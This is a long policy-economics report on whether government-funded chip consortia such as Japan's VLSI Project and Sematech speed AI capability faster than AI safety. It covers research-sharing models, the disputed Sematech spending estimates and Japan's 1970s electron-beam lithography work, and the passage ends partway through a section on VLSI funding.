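# Do Government Chip Consortia Speed Up AI Capabilities Faster Than Safety?

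## What a chip consortium is and how it bears on AI safety

A chip consortium is a group of competing chip firms that do research together, usually with government money. Chips, or semiconductors, are pieces of silicon that store and process information using tiny electrical switches called transistors. Japan's government and its big electronics companies ran an early consortium, the VLSI Project, in the late 1970s. American firms and the US Department of Defense responded by forming Sematech in 1987, and governments elsewhere have since adopted the model.

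Chip consortia affect artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems run on chips, and the leading systems need enormous numbers of them. Public money that improves chips therefore tends to raise AI capability, whatever the funders' goals. Capability here means what chips, or the AI systems that run on them, can do. AI safety means work that makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, including testing, security and alignment research (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend). It does not include workplace safety, the protection of chip workers and people living nearby from chemicals and accidents, on which the consortia have a separate record.

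### How a consortium differs from a subsidy

*The Benefits and Risks of Federal Funding for Sematech* (Webre, 1987), written for the Congressional Budget Office before Congress had funded Sematech, described how the consortium would work. Members would research better manufacturing techniques, try them on a pilot production line, and adapt the successful ones to many kinds of chip. Each company would do its own full-scale manufacturing. Members would get the results first, and other firms could license them for a royalty after a delay. Equipment makers would also spread the results by building them into the machines they sold to everybody.

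Rival companies accept joint research because they limit it to pre-competitive research, which is work on shared problems that does not decide who wins customers. In the VLSI Project, according to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the partners limited their joint work to "non-competition fields" and sent researchers from rival companies to a single laboratory. American antitrust law discouraged such joint research until 1984, when Congress passed a law that, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH*, drew on the Japanese example.

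The economic case for public funding rests on spillover, the benefit that one firm's research gives to firms that did not pay for it. Webre observed that chip makers put a good deal of effort into copying one another's products, and that rivals could pick up manufacturing improvements especially easily. A firm that expects this will spend less on such research than would be best for society. Case studies from other industries suggested that the return to society averaged about twice the return to the firm. The same reasoning applies to AI safety research, perhaps more strongly, because a developer that finds a way to prevent accidents cannot easily charge its competitors for it. But the argument shows only that firms will underfund such work. Someone must still decide to fund it, and the people who set up the chip consortia had other concerns.

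Under a plain subsidy, by contrast, the government pays a named company to build or expand a factory, and the company keeps what it learns there. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 funded both kinds of activity, with $39 billion for factories and equipment and $11 billion for research. According to *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, the factory money had reached 49 projects at 24 companies by July 2026. Bosch, for instance, won $225 million to expand and modernise a Californian plant that makes power-control chips. The line between subsidy and consortium has blurred lately because the Commerce Department, which runs the programme, has also used research money for awards to single companies, including $500 million for SandboxAQ to look for new chipmaking materials with AI.

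A national compute programme is a public scheme that pays for, hosts or allocates AI chips, data centres (buildings full of networked computers) or computing time. Its managers decide who may use chips that already exist. A chip consortium works years earlier, on how to make the next chips, and its managers may never meet the AI developers who end up using them. This distance from developers matters a good deal for AI safety, because a compute programme's managers can refuse a user or require testing as a condition of access, while a consortium's engineers negotiate only with each other.

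### The main bodies and what their founders wanted

| Body | Country | Dates | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSI Project | Japan | 1976–1979 | Finer manufacturing techniques for computer chips |
| imec | Belgium | 1984 to the present | Smaller, more powerful and more energy-efficient chips, and a new industry for Flanders |
| Sematech | United States | Founded 1987; no annual federal money by 1997 | Better chip manufacturing, to win back ground lost to Japan |
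| EUV LLC | United States | Agreement signed March 1997 | Commercial use of extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing finer circuits |
| National Semiconductor Technology Center | United States | Funded 2022; new charter April 2026 | Research, prototyping and training, for competitiveness and a secure supply chain |

Chip consortia have been funded in quite different ways. Japan's government paid about 29 billion of the VLSI Project's 73 billion yen, by METI's figures. Sematech split its costs between members and governments and was self-supporting a decade after its founding, according to DARPA's *SEMATECH*. In the EUV LLC, Intel, Motorola and AMD agreed to pay $250 million to three US Department of Energy laboratories, according to Schacht and McLoughlin's 1998 report to Congress, *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology*. The government contributed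 the technology, which the laboratories had created in the late 1980s as part of a missile defence programme. imec is an independent research institute that competing firms pay to work with. It started with a grant from the Flemish government and now earns most of its more than 940 million euros a year from companies, according to its *Living its legacy*. The EUV LLC and imec fit the term "consortium" a little loosely, but in both, firms pooled research on a foundation that taxpayers had helped to fund.

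The last column of the table doesn't mention AI safety. Congress justified Sematech by the country's "national economic and security interests," according to the United States Code's *Semiconductor Research* (2015). "Security" here meant military security, because planners feared that American weapons would come to depend on foreign chips. METI's retrospective on the VLSI Project judges it by market share and product sales. Even the National Semiconductor Technology Center, whose operator lost its award in 2025 while most of the facilities were still being planned, has a legal purpose of competitiveness and supply-chain security.

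So the evidence on AI safety is partly by analogy with older consortia. Nobody asked them to make AI safe, so their neglect of it doesn't show that they would have failed. Their records can show how such bodies treat goals that members have no commercial reason to pursue, and whether governments stick to the terms they set at the start. The research on these consortia is also thinner than their fame suggests. *Securing the Future* (2003), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found only three studies of Sematech "with any claim to rigor."

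### From public money to more capable AI

Manufacturers print circuits onto silicon discs with light, a step called lithography, and over the decades they have made the printed features smaller. Each round of shrinking is called a process generation and lets more transistors fit in the same area. Most consortium money goes toward developing the machines, materials and techniques for the next generation, or toward wasting fewer chips in the current one.

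Better manufacturing then makes chips cheaper. Webre expected lower prices to carry chips into factory robots, telecommunications equipment and computers, and the same reasoning applies to AI. Rahman finds in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the performance of AI chips, which developers use to train and run AI systems, has risen 36 per cent a year. Rahman attributes this to rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and designs specialised for AI. Prices have risen far more slowly than performance. The research group Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, allowing for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

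When computing gets cheaper, developers do bigger training runs, in which a system learns from data. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that more computing power, electricity and data have consistently led to better performance. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models, the most advanced systems of the kind behind chatbots, is growing about fivefold a year.

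Epoch AI estimates that most of that growth since 2010 has come from higher spending. A more detailed Epoch AI breakdown attributes about 40 per cent to the number of chips in a run, and a separate Epoch AI analysis attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. That leaves roughly a quarter for faster chips, though the estimates do not cover exactly the same models. Manufacturing research accounts for only part of that quarter, because chip designers did the rest, and any one consortium accounts for only part of the manufacturing share.

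This accounting probably understates the contribution of better chips, though, since developers buy so many partly because each one does so much more per dollar. At the P100's price for performance, the same computing would cost about 37 times what it costs on a GB300, and investors probably would not have paid for runs of today's size.

The EUV LLC is the clearest case of a consortium contributing to AI. Extreme ultraviolet light can print very fine lines because its wavelength is very short. Intel and its partners worked with the three laboratories to build a working prototype machine that used this light. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) calls the prototype the predecessor of the tools now sold by ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the finest layers of leading AI chips. The same volume finds a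 mixed record for public–private chip partnerships in general, so this outcome should not be taken as typical.

### Where safety could enter

Research is the earliest point at which a government could promote AI safety, by requiring a consortium or compute programme to spend part of its budget on it. The closest requirement in the law behind the National Semiconductor Technology Center is one of its four mandatory research areas, "metrology for security and supply chain verification." Metrology is the science of measurement, and the aim is to be able to check what a chip is and where it came from. That is mainly chip security, and it would help AI safety only if governments also used such checks to track where powerful AI chips go.

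Access rules come later in the chain and work through conditions, which are duties a firm accepts in return for public money or access. If the firm breaks a condition, a clawback lets the government recover money already paid. Sematech's grants limited combined government funding to half the cost of its research, required a yearly report from an independent auditor, and required the consortium to pass its technology to members quickly. These conditions covered money and know-how, but the same legal form could equally have imposed a duty to test products for dangerous uses. The first plan for the National Semiconductor Technology Center, which did not go ahead, would have provided another source of leverage, since paying members were to get the use of shared research facilities and equipment.

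Engineers could in principle build features into the chip itself that let someone verify its location or what kind of work it is doing. A consortium suits this better than most bodies because rivals could agree on one design, so none would lose customers by moving first. The consortium would have to start early, since manufacturers cannot easily change the circuits of a chip they have already sold.

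### What "faster than safety" means

Speed has no single unit, but three measures make the comparison between capabilities and safety testable: how the money is divided, how soon each side shows results, and whether safety conditions last.

The share of a programme's public funds that goes to AI safety rather than capability is the easiest measure to count, but also the easiest to misread. Lithography machines cost far more than researchers, so an even split would be a poor benchmark, and a small safety budget may buy a lot. This cost difference doesn't explain a share of zero. However, the older consortia necessarily score zero on AI safety, so the measure is more informative about the national compute programmes, whose funders had a choice.

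This report measures time from when public money first flows. On the capability side, it measures until someone uses a new tool, process or AI system, and on the safety side, until someone applies a test, standard or control. Publishing a safety plan does not count. Safety could do surprisingly well by this measure, because an access rule can take effect on the day a firm signs it, while extreme ultraviolet lithography took about a decade to get from the laboratory to a prototype. A government that asks for safety measures when chip research begins has years to develop them, but it loses that lead if it waits until the chips reach data centres.

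Measuring durability means tracking each condition from signature to the end of the programme and recording whether officials enforced, weakened or dropped it. Officials can drop terms quickly. Since January 2025, the Commerce Department has agreed to remove childcare requirements from some of its chip awards. A safety rule has no effect if it lapses before the capability it was meant to govern arrives.

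The measures can disagree. A programme might spend 2 per cent of its funds on AI safety, have a working test within a year and enforce it for a decade, and it would be wrong to call that a defeat for safety. The measures also don't show whether the programme changed anything. That depends on what would have happened without it, which is hard to judge in the chip industry. METI estimates that government subsidies to the companies in the VLSI Project came to at most 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of their sales between 1973 and 1984. Firms that large might have done much of the research anyway.

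### Three claims about coordinated money

A common claim is that coordinated public money concentrates capability in a few firms. Sematech's planners limited membership to American-owned companies and gave members a head start on the results, but Webre expected the technology to spread in time to every chip maker, at home and abroad. The effect of concentration on AI safety is debatable, because a regulator can watch four developers more easily than forty, but four with state backing are better able to refuse its demands.

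Another claim is that joint programmes make rivals share information. Sematech offers some support for this, since about 220 of its 650 to 700 staff in its early years were on loan from member companies, according to *Implementing the CHIPS Act* by the think tank CSIS. If competing chip makers could share what they knew about faulty equipment, AI developers might share what they know about dangerous failures. The analogy is weakest on motive, because every chip maker gained when a common tool worked better, while an AI company that reports a dangerous failure in its own system may simply lose business.

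Finally, some claim that governments could require safety through the conditions they attach to public money. Governments can attach conditions, but it is less clear what they can achieve with them. CSIS credits Sematech's survival partly to how little the Pentagon demanded. The agreement between Sematech and the Pentagon set no technical objectives, the grants came without fixed targets, and managers changed the research programme when they saw fit. If CSIS is right, writing strict AI safety duties into a research consortium would take away some of the freedom that helped Sematech survive. The auditor and the cap on public funding suggest that some conditions do little harm, but neither told engineers what to work on, and a safety requirement would have to.

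## How pooling research changed what firms spent

The companies in Japan's VLSI Project might have done much of its research without government help, and the same could be true of any consortium. To test this for Sematech, economists used company accounts to compare what members and other American chip makers spent on research before and after Sematech began. They disagree about how much the comparison can show.

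Fourteen American companies, among them IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, incorporated Sematech in August 1987. Congress authorised federal support that December. According to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), the federal government planned to contribute $100 million a year for five years towards an annual budget of about $200 million. The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) counted state and local money in the public half, which put the federal share a little under 50 per cent.

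Sematech's members paid dues linked to their chip sales and lent engineers to its site in Austin, Texas. Sematech could not sell chips, and it placed no limits on the research members did on their own. So a company could respond to the joint programme by cutting its own research.

Federal funding for Sematech lasted longer than planned. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, described the consortium's early years at a symposium, published in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003). Some members had expected Sematech to give them the next generation of chip technology, while others wanted to work together on manufacturing, and the consortium spent heavily on production lines before they agreed. The government extended its support by four years and, by Moore's figures, paid about $850 million in all.

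GAO complained in 1992 that nobody had decided at the start when the government should stop paying Sematech. It suggested that Congress could continue the payments until American firms matched the Japanese in equipment, cost and yield (the share of chips that work), or could lower the government's percentage of the funding each year. Sematech's officials proposed continuing until one of the largest members quit because it no longer benefited enough. In mid-1994 Sematech announced that it would give up the subsidy, which ended in fiscal 1996.

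### Commitment and sharing

*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) contrasts two reasons rival firms might pool research. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, firms use the consortium to pay jointly for work that each would underfund alone because its benefits spread to rivals. If every member agrees to pay, total research spending rises.

Under the "sharing" hypothesis, firms were duplicating each other's research before they pooled it. Fourteen companies might each buy the same new machine and spend months finding its faults. With pooling, they can share one set of tests and learn the same things for less money, so total spending falls.

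Irwin and Klenow thought a subsidy was justified only if Sematech worked through commitment, because firms already have private reasons to stop duplicating one another's work. They also saw a weakness in this explanation. Membership was voluntary, and companies could leave with two years' notice, so each should have been tempted to let the others pay for research that would leak to it anyway. They argued that Sematech needed both the subsidy and its rule giving members early access to new equipment to hold the group together.

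Webre's 1987 forecast for Congress leaned towards the view that Sematech would commit firms to more research. Chip makers then spent only $200 million to $300 million a year on manufacturing research, and equipment makers another $500 million, so the $250 million a year planned for Sematech would raise the total by about a third. Members might, however, find some of the money by doing less research on product design. Webre also warned that duplicated research can be useful, because firms with separate programmes try more approaches, whereas a consortium that settles on one could choose badly and let foreign competitors overtake the whole industry.

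The distinction matters for whether consortia speed up capability. If commitment was at work, public money paid for research that nobody would otherwise have done, and chips should have improved faster. If members only shared research, they ended up with the same knowledge they would have had anyway and kept the savings.

### The arithmetic of sharing

Irwin and Klenow turned the sharing hypothesis into a formula. They measured a firm's "effective research", meaning all the research that adds to its knowledge, whether the firm did it alone or got it from the consortium:

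effective research = own research + (1 + subsidy rate) × usefulness × pooled research

Pooled research is the sum of the members' fees. The subsidy rate is 1 if the government matches those fees dollar for dollar. Usefulness is the value to one firm of a dollar that the consortium spends, compared with a dollar spent in the firm's own laboratories. At a usefulness of 0.1, each member gets ten cents of value from every dollar the consortium spends, including the dollars that the other members and the government put in.

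If 14 firms of equal size each pay 1 per cent of their sales, their fees total 14 per cent of one firm's sales, and the government's match doubles that to 28 per cent. If each firm gets a tenth of the value of the pooled research, that is worth 2.8 per cent of its sales.

The formula also assumes that a firm can replace its own research with pooled research without loss. A firm keeps adding projects until the next one would not pay for itself. The consortium does some of the projects the firm had planned, but it doesn't change whether the next one would pay for itself. The firm therefore wants the same amount of effective research as before, and it cuts its own programme by 2.8 per cent of sales. After the consortium fee of 1 per cent of sales, its total spending falls by 1.8 per cent of sales. In general, the fall is (28 × usefulness − 1) per cent of sales.

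The calculation below is for a firm that spent 10 per cent of its sales on research before joining, roughly the level among Sematech's members. All figures are percentages of sales.

| Usefulness | Value of the pool to the firm | Own research after joining | Total spending, with the fee | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| 0.036 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 8.2 | −1.8 |
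| 0.2 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 5.4 | −4.6 |
| 0.36 | 10 | 0 | 1 | −9 |

At 0.36, the firm would close its own laboratories. Members still did most of their research themselves, so Irwin and Klenow concluded that the true figure must be well below 0.36.

Much of the calculated cut in firms' spending comes from the government's match. Without it, a usefulness of 0.1 would cut a member's spending by 0.4 per cent of sales instead of 1.8. So under pure sharing, most of the taxpayer's contribution replaces research that the firms would have paid for. Sharing also requires a minimum fee, since a firm free to choose its own contribution would pay next to nothing and rely on what the others paid.

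### What the company accounts showed

Irwin and Klenow tested the idea on 71 American firms in Compustat, a database of company accounts, using 689 annual records from 1970 to 1993. Their sample covered companies whose main business was chips, so it included only six of the 14 members and left out IBM, AT&T and other large ones.

Members' research spending rose from 10.5 per cent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 per cent afterwards, much less than the non-members' rise from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent. But many young companies entered the industry in the 1980s, and they may have raised the non-members' average because newcomers do a lot of research before they have much to sell. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each firm with its own record and removed swings that affected the whole industry. They also allowed for each firm's age and, because companies change research budgets slowly, its research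 spending in the previous year.

With those adjustments, they estimated that membership reduced research spending by about 1.4 percentage points of sales. In 1991 the six members had sales of $20.7 billion and spent $2.2 billion on research. The estimate implies that without Sematech they would have spent about 12 per cent of sales, or $2.5 billion. That saving of about $300 million a year, three times the federal contribution, is the study's best-known result. Across the whole sample, the estimated reduction in research spending was 9 per cent.

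A fall of that size fits the sharing hypothesis but is hard to reconcile with the formula. Because fees were capped, the largest members paid much less than 1 per cent of sales, so the pool was smaller relative to their size than the 14-firm example assumes. Sematech's entire $200 million budget equalled about 6 per cent of the average sales of the six members. For a pool that small to cut their spending by 1.4 points, usefulness would have to be about 0.3, compared with 0.09 in the equal-firm version. Each member would have had to value nearly a third of Sematech's work as highly as its own. That seems a lot for a consortium whose members had spent the first years disagreeing about its purpose, which is a reason to suspect that the true saving was smaller.

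Irwin and Klenow also noted that their method could only compare members with non-members. If non-members raised their research budgets to keep up with Sematech, a gap would open even if members had cut nothing. They also noted that membership wasn't random, since the members were mostly big companies. When they asked all 14 members whether Sematech had changed their total research spending, five replied. Three reported no effect because their fees had come out of an unchanged research budget, and two said that Sematech had let them spend less.

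Moore's account is consistent with this. He told the symposium that once a change in antitrust law let rivals talk, they found they were all working on essentially the same problems, and that their internal research became more efficient, with less duplication and fewer dead ends. This is one executive's recollection, and Intel was among Sematech's strongest supporters, but he describes research sharing almost exactly.

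The profit figures are weaker evidence of sharing than they seem. If members learned as much as before for less money, their profits should have risen at once by the amount saved. Irwin and Klenow estimated that members' return on sales rose by 5 to 7 points relative to non-members and judged this broadly consistent with sharing, but a research saving of 1.4 points cannot account for most of such a rise. They named several likelier causes of the industry's recovery, including a weaker dollar, a trade agreement with Japan, and the growing importance of microprocessors, the chips that run computers, relative to memory chips. Intel, the leading microprocessor company, was a member. The study found no clear effect on members' investment, and their productivity varied too much from year to year to support any conclusion.

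### Errors in the original figures

Kenneth Flamm and Qifei Wang of the University of Texas at Austin reran the analysis using some of Irwin and Klenow's data and computer code, but could not reproduce many of the published results (*SEMATECH Revisited*, 2003). The original table had swapped the figures for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets.

They also found a misplaced decimal point in Irwin and Klenow's results, which were given in percentage points. An estimate of −1.04 should have been −0.01. It came from the simplest version of the test, which counted every company equally. The corrected estimate showed no effect. The version that gave more weight to companies with more assets still showed a fall of about 1.5 points.

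The mix of companies was another problem. Of the 71 firms, 12 were not directly involved in making chips, 10 designed chips without manufacturing them, and 11 made only simple parts such as single transistors. Another 11, including all six Sematech members, made many kinds of chip, and the remaining 27 made a narrower range. Flamm and Wang repeated the test on more comparable groups and then added 46 firms and five more years of accounts.

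The table gives the estimated change in members' research spending, in percentage points of sales. The standard errors, in brackets, measure how far off an estimate could be by chance. As a rule of thumb, an estimate should be about twice its standard error to count as different from zero.

| Companies compared | Every company counts equally | Larger companies count more |
|---|---|---|
| All 71, to 1993, as first published | −1.04 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.45) |
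| All 71, to 1993, recalculated | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) |
| Broad producers only, to 1993 | −0.21 (0.90) | −1.29 (1.14) |
| Broad and narrow producers, to 1993 | −0.68 (0.71) | −1.52 (0.55) |
| Broad and narrow producers, to 1998 | −3.96 (5.04) | −2.25 (0.69) |

None of the recalculated figures in the middle column passes the test. All of those in the right-hand column do, except the comparison with the companies most like the members. Weighting by size is useful for measuring the change in the industry's total research budget, since a few large companies accounted for most of it, but it is less useful for judging how joining affected an ordinary member. Together, the two columns suggest that any saving occurred mainly at the biggest companies.

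If the weighted estimates are right, the eventual saving was larger than the first-year figure, because each year's budget depended partly on the previous year's. A cut of 1.5 points in one year would have grown to about 2.3 points over time. But when the data cover only a short run of years, estimates are biased if the analysis uses last year's spending to explain this year's and also gives every company its own average. Flamm and Wang tried a standard remedy, analyzing year-to-year changes, but the standard errors became so large that the apparent saving of 1989 to 1992 was no longer distinguishable from zero.

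Flamm and Wang had hoped that adding firms and years would make their estimates more precise, but the errors grew. One likely reason is that Sematech's effect was not constant. The consortium started slowly, and between 1989 and 1992 it moved much of its money from its own production line to makers of chipmaking equipment. When Flamm and Wang let the effect vary by period, 1998 stood out. Other chip makers raised their research spending sharply that year, while members held theirs back by about five percentage points of sales. Flamm and Wang speculated that joint work in the preceding years had put the members ahead and let them spend less. But foreign companies also joined in 1998, and their money may have reduced what the American members had to spend.

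At the symposium, Flamm said that members did neither more nor less research than other companies, but in their paper, Flamm and Wang conclude, with reservations, that Sematech seems to have reduced members' spending somewhat. Together with the members' replies and Moore's testimony, this makes a modest fall in spending look more likely than a rise. The $300 million figure is much less certain and should not be treated as a measured fact about consortia.

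### Why a fall in spending proves less than it seems to

Flamm and Wang argued that even a real saving would not show which hypothesis was right, because firms that commit to joint research can end up spending less. When little of a company's research leaks to its rivals, the research mostly helps it take their customers. Rivals that set their research budgets together to maximize their combined profits will therefore spend less than they would separately. Commitment raises spending only when a lot of the research leaks.

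A more basic objection is that pooled and private research may be complements rather than substitutes, meaning that each makes the other more worthwhile. Suppose a product needs $30 million of preliminary experiments and then $20 million of development that each company must do in its own way, and would earn a company $45 million. A company working alone would lose $5 million, so it doesn't start. If two companies split the experiments, each spends $35 million and comes out $10 million ahead. Sharing therefore raises each company's research spending from nothing to $35 million. The whole inference from falling budgets depends on the two kinds of research being substitutes, and Flamm and Wang found no evidence on whether they were substitutes or complements at Sematech.

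If sharing research makes chip production cheaper, the business becomes more profitable and attracts new companies, whose own research spending would offset part of what the members save.

Irwin and Klenow's conclusion about subsidies is less well supported than their estimate. They held that sharing research does not justify public funding. Flamm and Wang answered with an argument the economist Kenneth Arrow made in 1962. Even an inventor with a perfect patent cannot charge each buyer exactly what the invention is worth to that buyer, so society gains more than the inventor does, and some worthwhile research goes undone. This might justify a subsidy even if no knowledge leaked between firms. But a subsidy might also be wasteful, since companies racing for the same patent can spend too much. Flamm and Wang left open whether a subsidy was justified for Sematech.

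Two other studies measured the benefits of collaboration. Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, calculated the rate of return that members earned on a sample of Sematech projects completed by April 1993. Member companies had never kept consistent records of their gains, so the researchers relied on what companies told them. They counted a benefit as zero when a company would not put a number on it, so they thought their estimates were probably too low. They did not examine the members' own research budgets or the public's return on its money, and one would expect a good private return under either hypothesis.

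The other study, a 1996 doctoral dissertation by John Horrigan, followed share prices after Sematech announced technical results. As Flamm and Wang describe it, the announcements raised the shares of members that made both chips and the machines that use them, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but did little for specialist chip makers such as Intel. There was also some sign that companies outside the consortium benefited. This modestly supports commitment, because it suggests that at least some of Sematech's work produced knowledge that reached non-members.

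### What members paid when the subsidy ended

The end of the subsidy gave a measure of what Sematech was worth to its members, which neither the accounts nor the surveys could provide. While the government matched their fees, members got two dollars of research for every dollar they paid. Without the match, the consortium's work has to be twice as useful for membership to pay for itself, so the break-even usefulness in the example with 14 equal firms rises from 0.036 to 0.07.

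Most of Sematech's members stayed and paid more. At the start, 14 members together paid about $100 million. By June 1997, ten members were funding the whole budget of about $150 million a year, according to *193-nanometer lithography next challenge for Sematech* (Rhea, 1997). Flamm and Wang treated only one finding about Sematech as certain, which was that a substantial portion of its members must have judged it worth the money, because they kept buying its output at full price.

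The payments are better evidence than the members' earlier statements. In 1992 the trade publication Tech Monitor reported a survey in which ten of 12 members said they would not pay more to make up for lost federal money, and only half said they were breaking even or better. Congress was then deciding whether to renew the subsidy, so members had good reason to sound reluctant to pay.

Irwin and Klenow had argued that a consortium held together by commitment would need both the subsidy and exclusive early access to equipment. Sematech suspended exclusive access in late 1991, leaving members only the right to be first in line, and the subsidy ended five years later. Most of the large members stayed and kept paying without either. This suggests that they were getting something that outsiders could not get, which fits sharing better than joint funding of work that anyone could copy.

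The three early departures fit this pattern too. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, all complaining that Sematech had moved away from developing manufacturing processes and towards giving cash to equipment companies. Spending on projects with equipment makers had risen from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991. Any chipmaker could eventually buy the improved machines, so the three firms were objecting to research that would also benefit non-members. But 11 members stayed and kept funding it, so commitment probably explains part of why Sematech held together.

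We can infer from a company's decision to stay what membership was worth to that company, but not what taxpayers got in return. The companies still paying in 1997 were also the ones that had gained most, since the dissatisfied ones had already left. In 1998 Tech Monitor reported that even Motorola, which was contributing $20 million a year, had given notice that it would leave unless Sematech's research priorities moved closer to its own. National Semiconductor had left the year before. Sematech's budget had fallen to about $140 million even though five foreign companies had joined.

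The budgets before and after 1996 give a rough idea of what the public money added in the later years. When about $100 million a year of public funding ended, the members replaced about half of it, which brought their own spending to $150 million. If they would have paid that much earlier, the subsidy added some $50 million of joint research a year, and the other half paid for research the members would have funded themselves. The chip industry was much larger and richer by 1997, so the members might have paid less in 1990, in which case the subsidy added more.

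The case for public money is stronger at the start of a consortium. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who moderated the National Research Council panel, doubted that Sematech would have formed without the government, whose involvement made companies feel they had to join. David Mowery of the University of California at Berkeley agreed that federal money had been an important catalyst, but he asked whether it had to last eight or nine years and suggested that a shorter grant or a long-term loan might have worked as well.

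### If the benefits of AI safety research leak

Nobody has run a comparable test on AI developers, so applying the model to them is inference. The commitment hypothesis is the relevant one for safety research whose benefits spill over to other firms, such as a published method for detecting when a system is deceiving its users. A joint body with public money could raise total spending on such research.

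Sematech's way of rewarding members would be a bad fit for a safety consortium. Members got new equipment months before outsiders, who lost some sales because of the delay. Withholding a safety method for a year would leave outsiders' systems more dangerous, which defeats the consortium's purpose. A safety consortium would therefore have to rely more on subsidy or on a legal duty to contribute. It would also be more fragile than Sematech when the subsidy ended, because members could leave and still receive the benefits.

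Other safety work probably involves a good deal of duplication. If several developers each build similar tests for the same dangerous abilities, a shared set would let each of them learn as much for less money, and in the model they could spend the savings on capability. The share of money going to safety could then fall while the amount of effective safety research stayed the same, which makes it harder to judge a programme by that share.

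The formula gives a more encouraging result where private safety budgets are small. Chip makers could cut their own research when the consortium took over some of it because they had large research budgets. Suppose 14 equal developers each pay a hypothetical 1 per cent of sales, their entire safety research budget, into a pool that the government matches. At a usefulness of 0.1, each gets research worth 2.8 per cent of its sales. Even if every developer closed its own safety programme, each would have nearly three times as much effective safety research as before for the same outlay, or 1.4 times as much without the match.

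The example assumes that pooled work can replace a developer's own, but for some tasks it cannot. Someone inside the company has to examine its unreleased systems and fix the problems that tests reveal. For these tasks, pooled work is better treated as a complement to the developer's own. A good shared test makes it cheaper to look for problems, and a company that would not have built the test might be willing to run it. Pooling would then raise each developer's safety spending as well as the joint total.

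Rivalry may also be less of an obstacle to joint research on AI safety than it was in chips. A chip maker loses when a competitor's costs fall, so chip makers that plan research together may choose to do less of it. An AI developer may gain when a competitor's system becomes safer, because one company's serious accident could bring new rules or lost customers for all of them. Developers that planned safety research together with this in mind would fund more of it than they would separately. The effect would be weaker for methods that also made a system more useful to customers, since each developer would want to keep that advantage to itself.

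A government that paid for such a consortium would want to know whether its money had added any safety research. Irwin and Klenow had only total research budgets, and more than a decade of accounts from dozens of companies did not settle how pooling had changed them. There are far fewer leading AI developers than there were chip makers, so comparing members with non-members would give even weaker evidence. The government would do better to require each developer to report its safety spending separately, starting before the first payment.

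## Whether consortia made chips advance faster

A consortium can reduce its members' research spending and still deliver the next process generation sooner if the joint work is good enough. Research budgets cannot show whether that happened, so the evidence has to come from patents, prices and chip release dates. Japan's VLSI Project is a good first case because its founders were racing a deadline.

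### The VLSI Project

In the spring of 1974, Japan's trade ministry (MITI, now METI), the state telephone company and the computer makers received an anonymous document warning that IBM would soon build computers around megabit memory chips, which store about a million bits each. Tani, in *超LSI国家プロジェクト* ("The VLSI National Project"), traces the information to an American antitrust case in which IBM had to explain its plans. One leaked item gave 1980 as the target date.

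Japanese companies were then moving from 4-kilobit to 16-kilobit chips. Each memory generation held four times as much data as the one before and took about three years to develop. Okuyama (2011) calculates in *半導体の歴史* ("The History of Semiconductors") that at that rate Japan would have reached one-megabit chips in 1988. To match IBM, Japanese companies would have had to move twice as fast.

Kiyonori Sakakibara interviewed participants and read the project's records for *From Imitation to Innovation* (1983), which traces the idea of a shared laboratory to politicians in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party. The companies wanted money they could spend as they chose, and MITI doubted that rivals would work together. The politicians made the laboratory a condition of funding, and in March 1976 Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba formed a four-year research association.

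The association ran a joint laboratory in a wing of NEC's research centre at Kawasaki, where about 100 researchers worked on basic problems. It also ran two laboratories for applied work, one for Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi and one for NEC and Toshiba, at sites scattered among the companies. The five firms argued for about six months over where to put the joint laboratory. Sigurdson (2004), in *VLSI Revisited*, records that it had its own entrance and dining room so that NEC would gain no advantage from hosting it.

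Yasuo Tarui, an engineer from a MITI laboratory, ran the research and asked the companies for people by name. The researchers worked in six teams, each with a leader from a different organisation and members from a mix of companies. Tarui later attributed the success partly to keeping the joint work pre-competitive, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation*. The laboratory left out even design techniques that were close to products.

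Three of the six teams worked on drawing finer patterns, mostly with electron beams. Ordinary lithography prints with light, and the image blurs as the lines become very fine. An electron beam can draw much finer lines, but it is slow because it has to trace the pattern piece by piece. By 1980 the teams had built three kinds of electron-beam machine that could draw lines of a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) or less at high speed.

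Another team worked on silicon crystals but did not grow its own. Okuyama says the team gathered the five companies' requirements, ordered silicon discs from specialist suppliers, tested them together and reported back. Each supplier learned what several customers needed and could make one disc that suited them all.

The project was much less collaborative than its reputation. It produced more than 1,000 patent applications, about half of them from the joint laboratory. Researchers from different companies were joint inventors on only 16 per cent, though Tarui thought even that showed real interaction. According to *"Hybrid" Organizations*, the National Academies' study of such bodies, the companies did most of the research in their separate laboratories.

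### How much the government paid

Published figures for the public share range from 22 to 60 per cent, mostly because they use different totals. Kiyonori Sakakibara gives 30 billion yen of public money out of 70 billion, and the museum's and ministries' totals range from 70 billion to 110 billion. Mariko Sakakibara, in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*, counts 130 billion yen over the longer period from 1975 to 1985 and puts the government's share at 22 per cent, which is about 29 billion yen, the same sum METI reports. The government therefore paid roughly 30 billion yen, or about 40 per cent of the four-year project.

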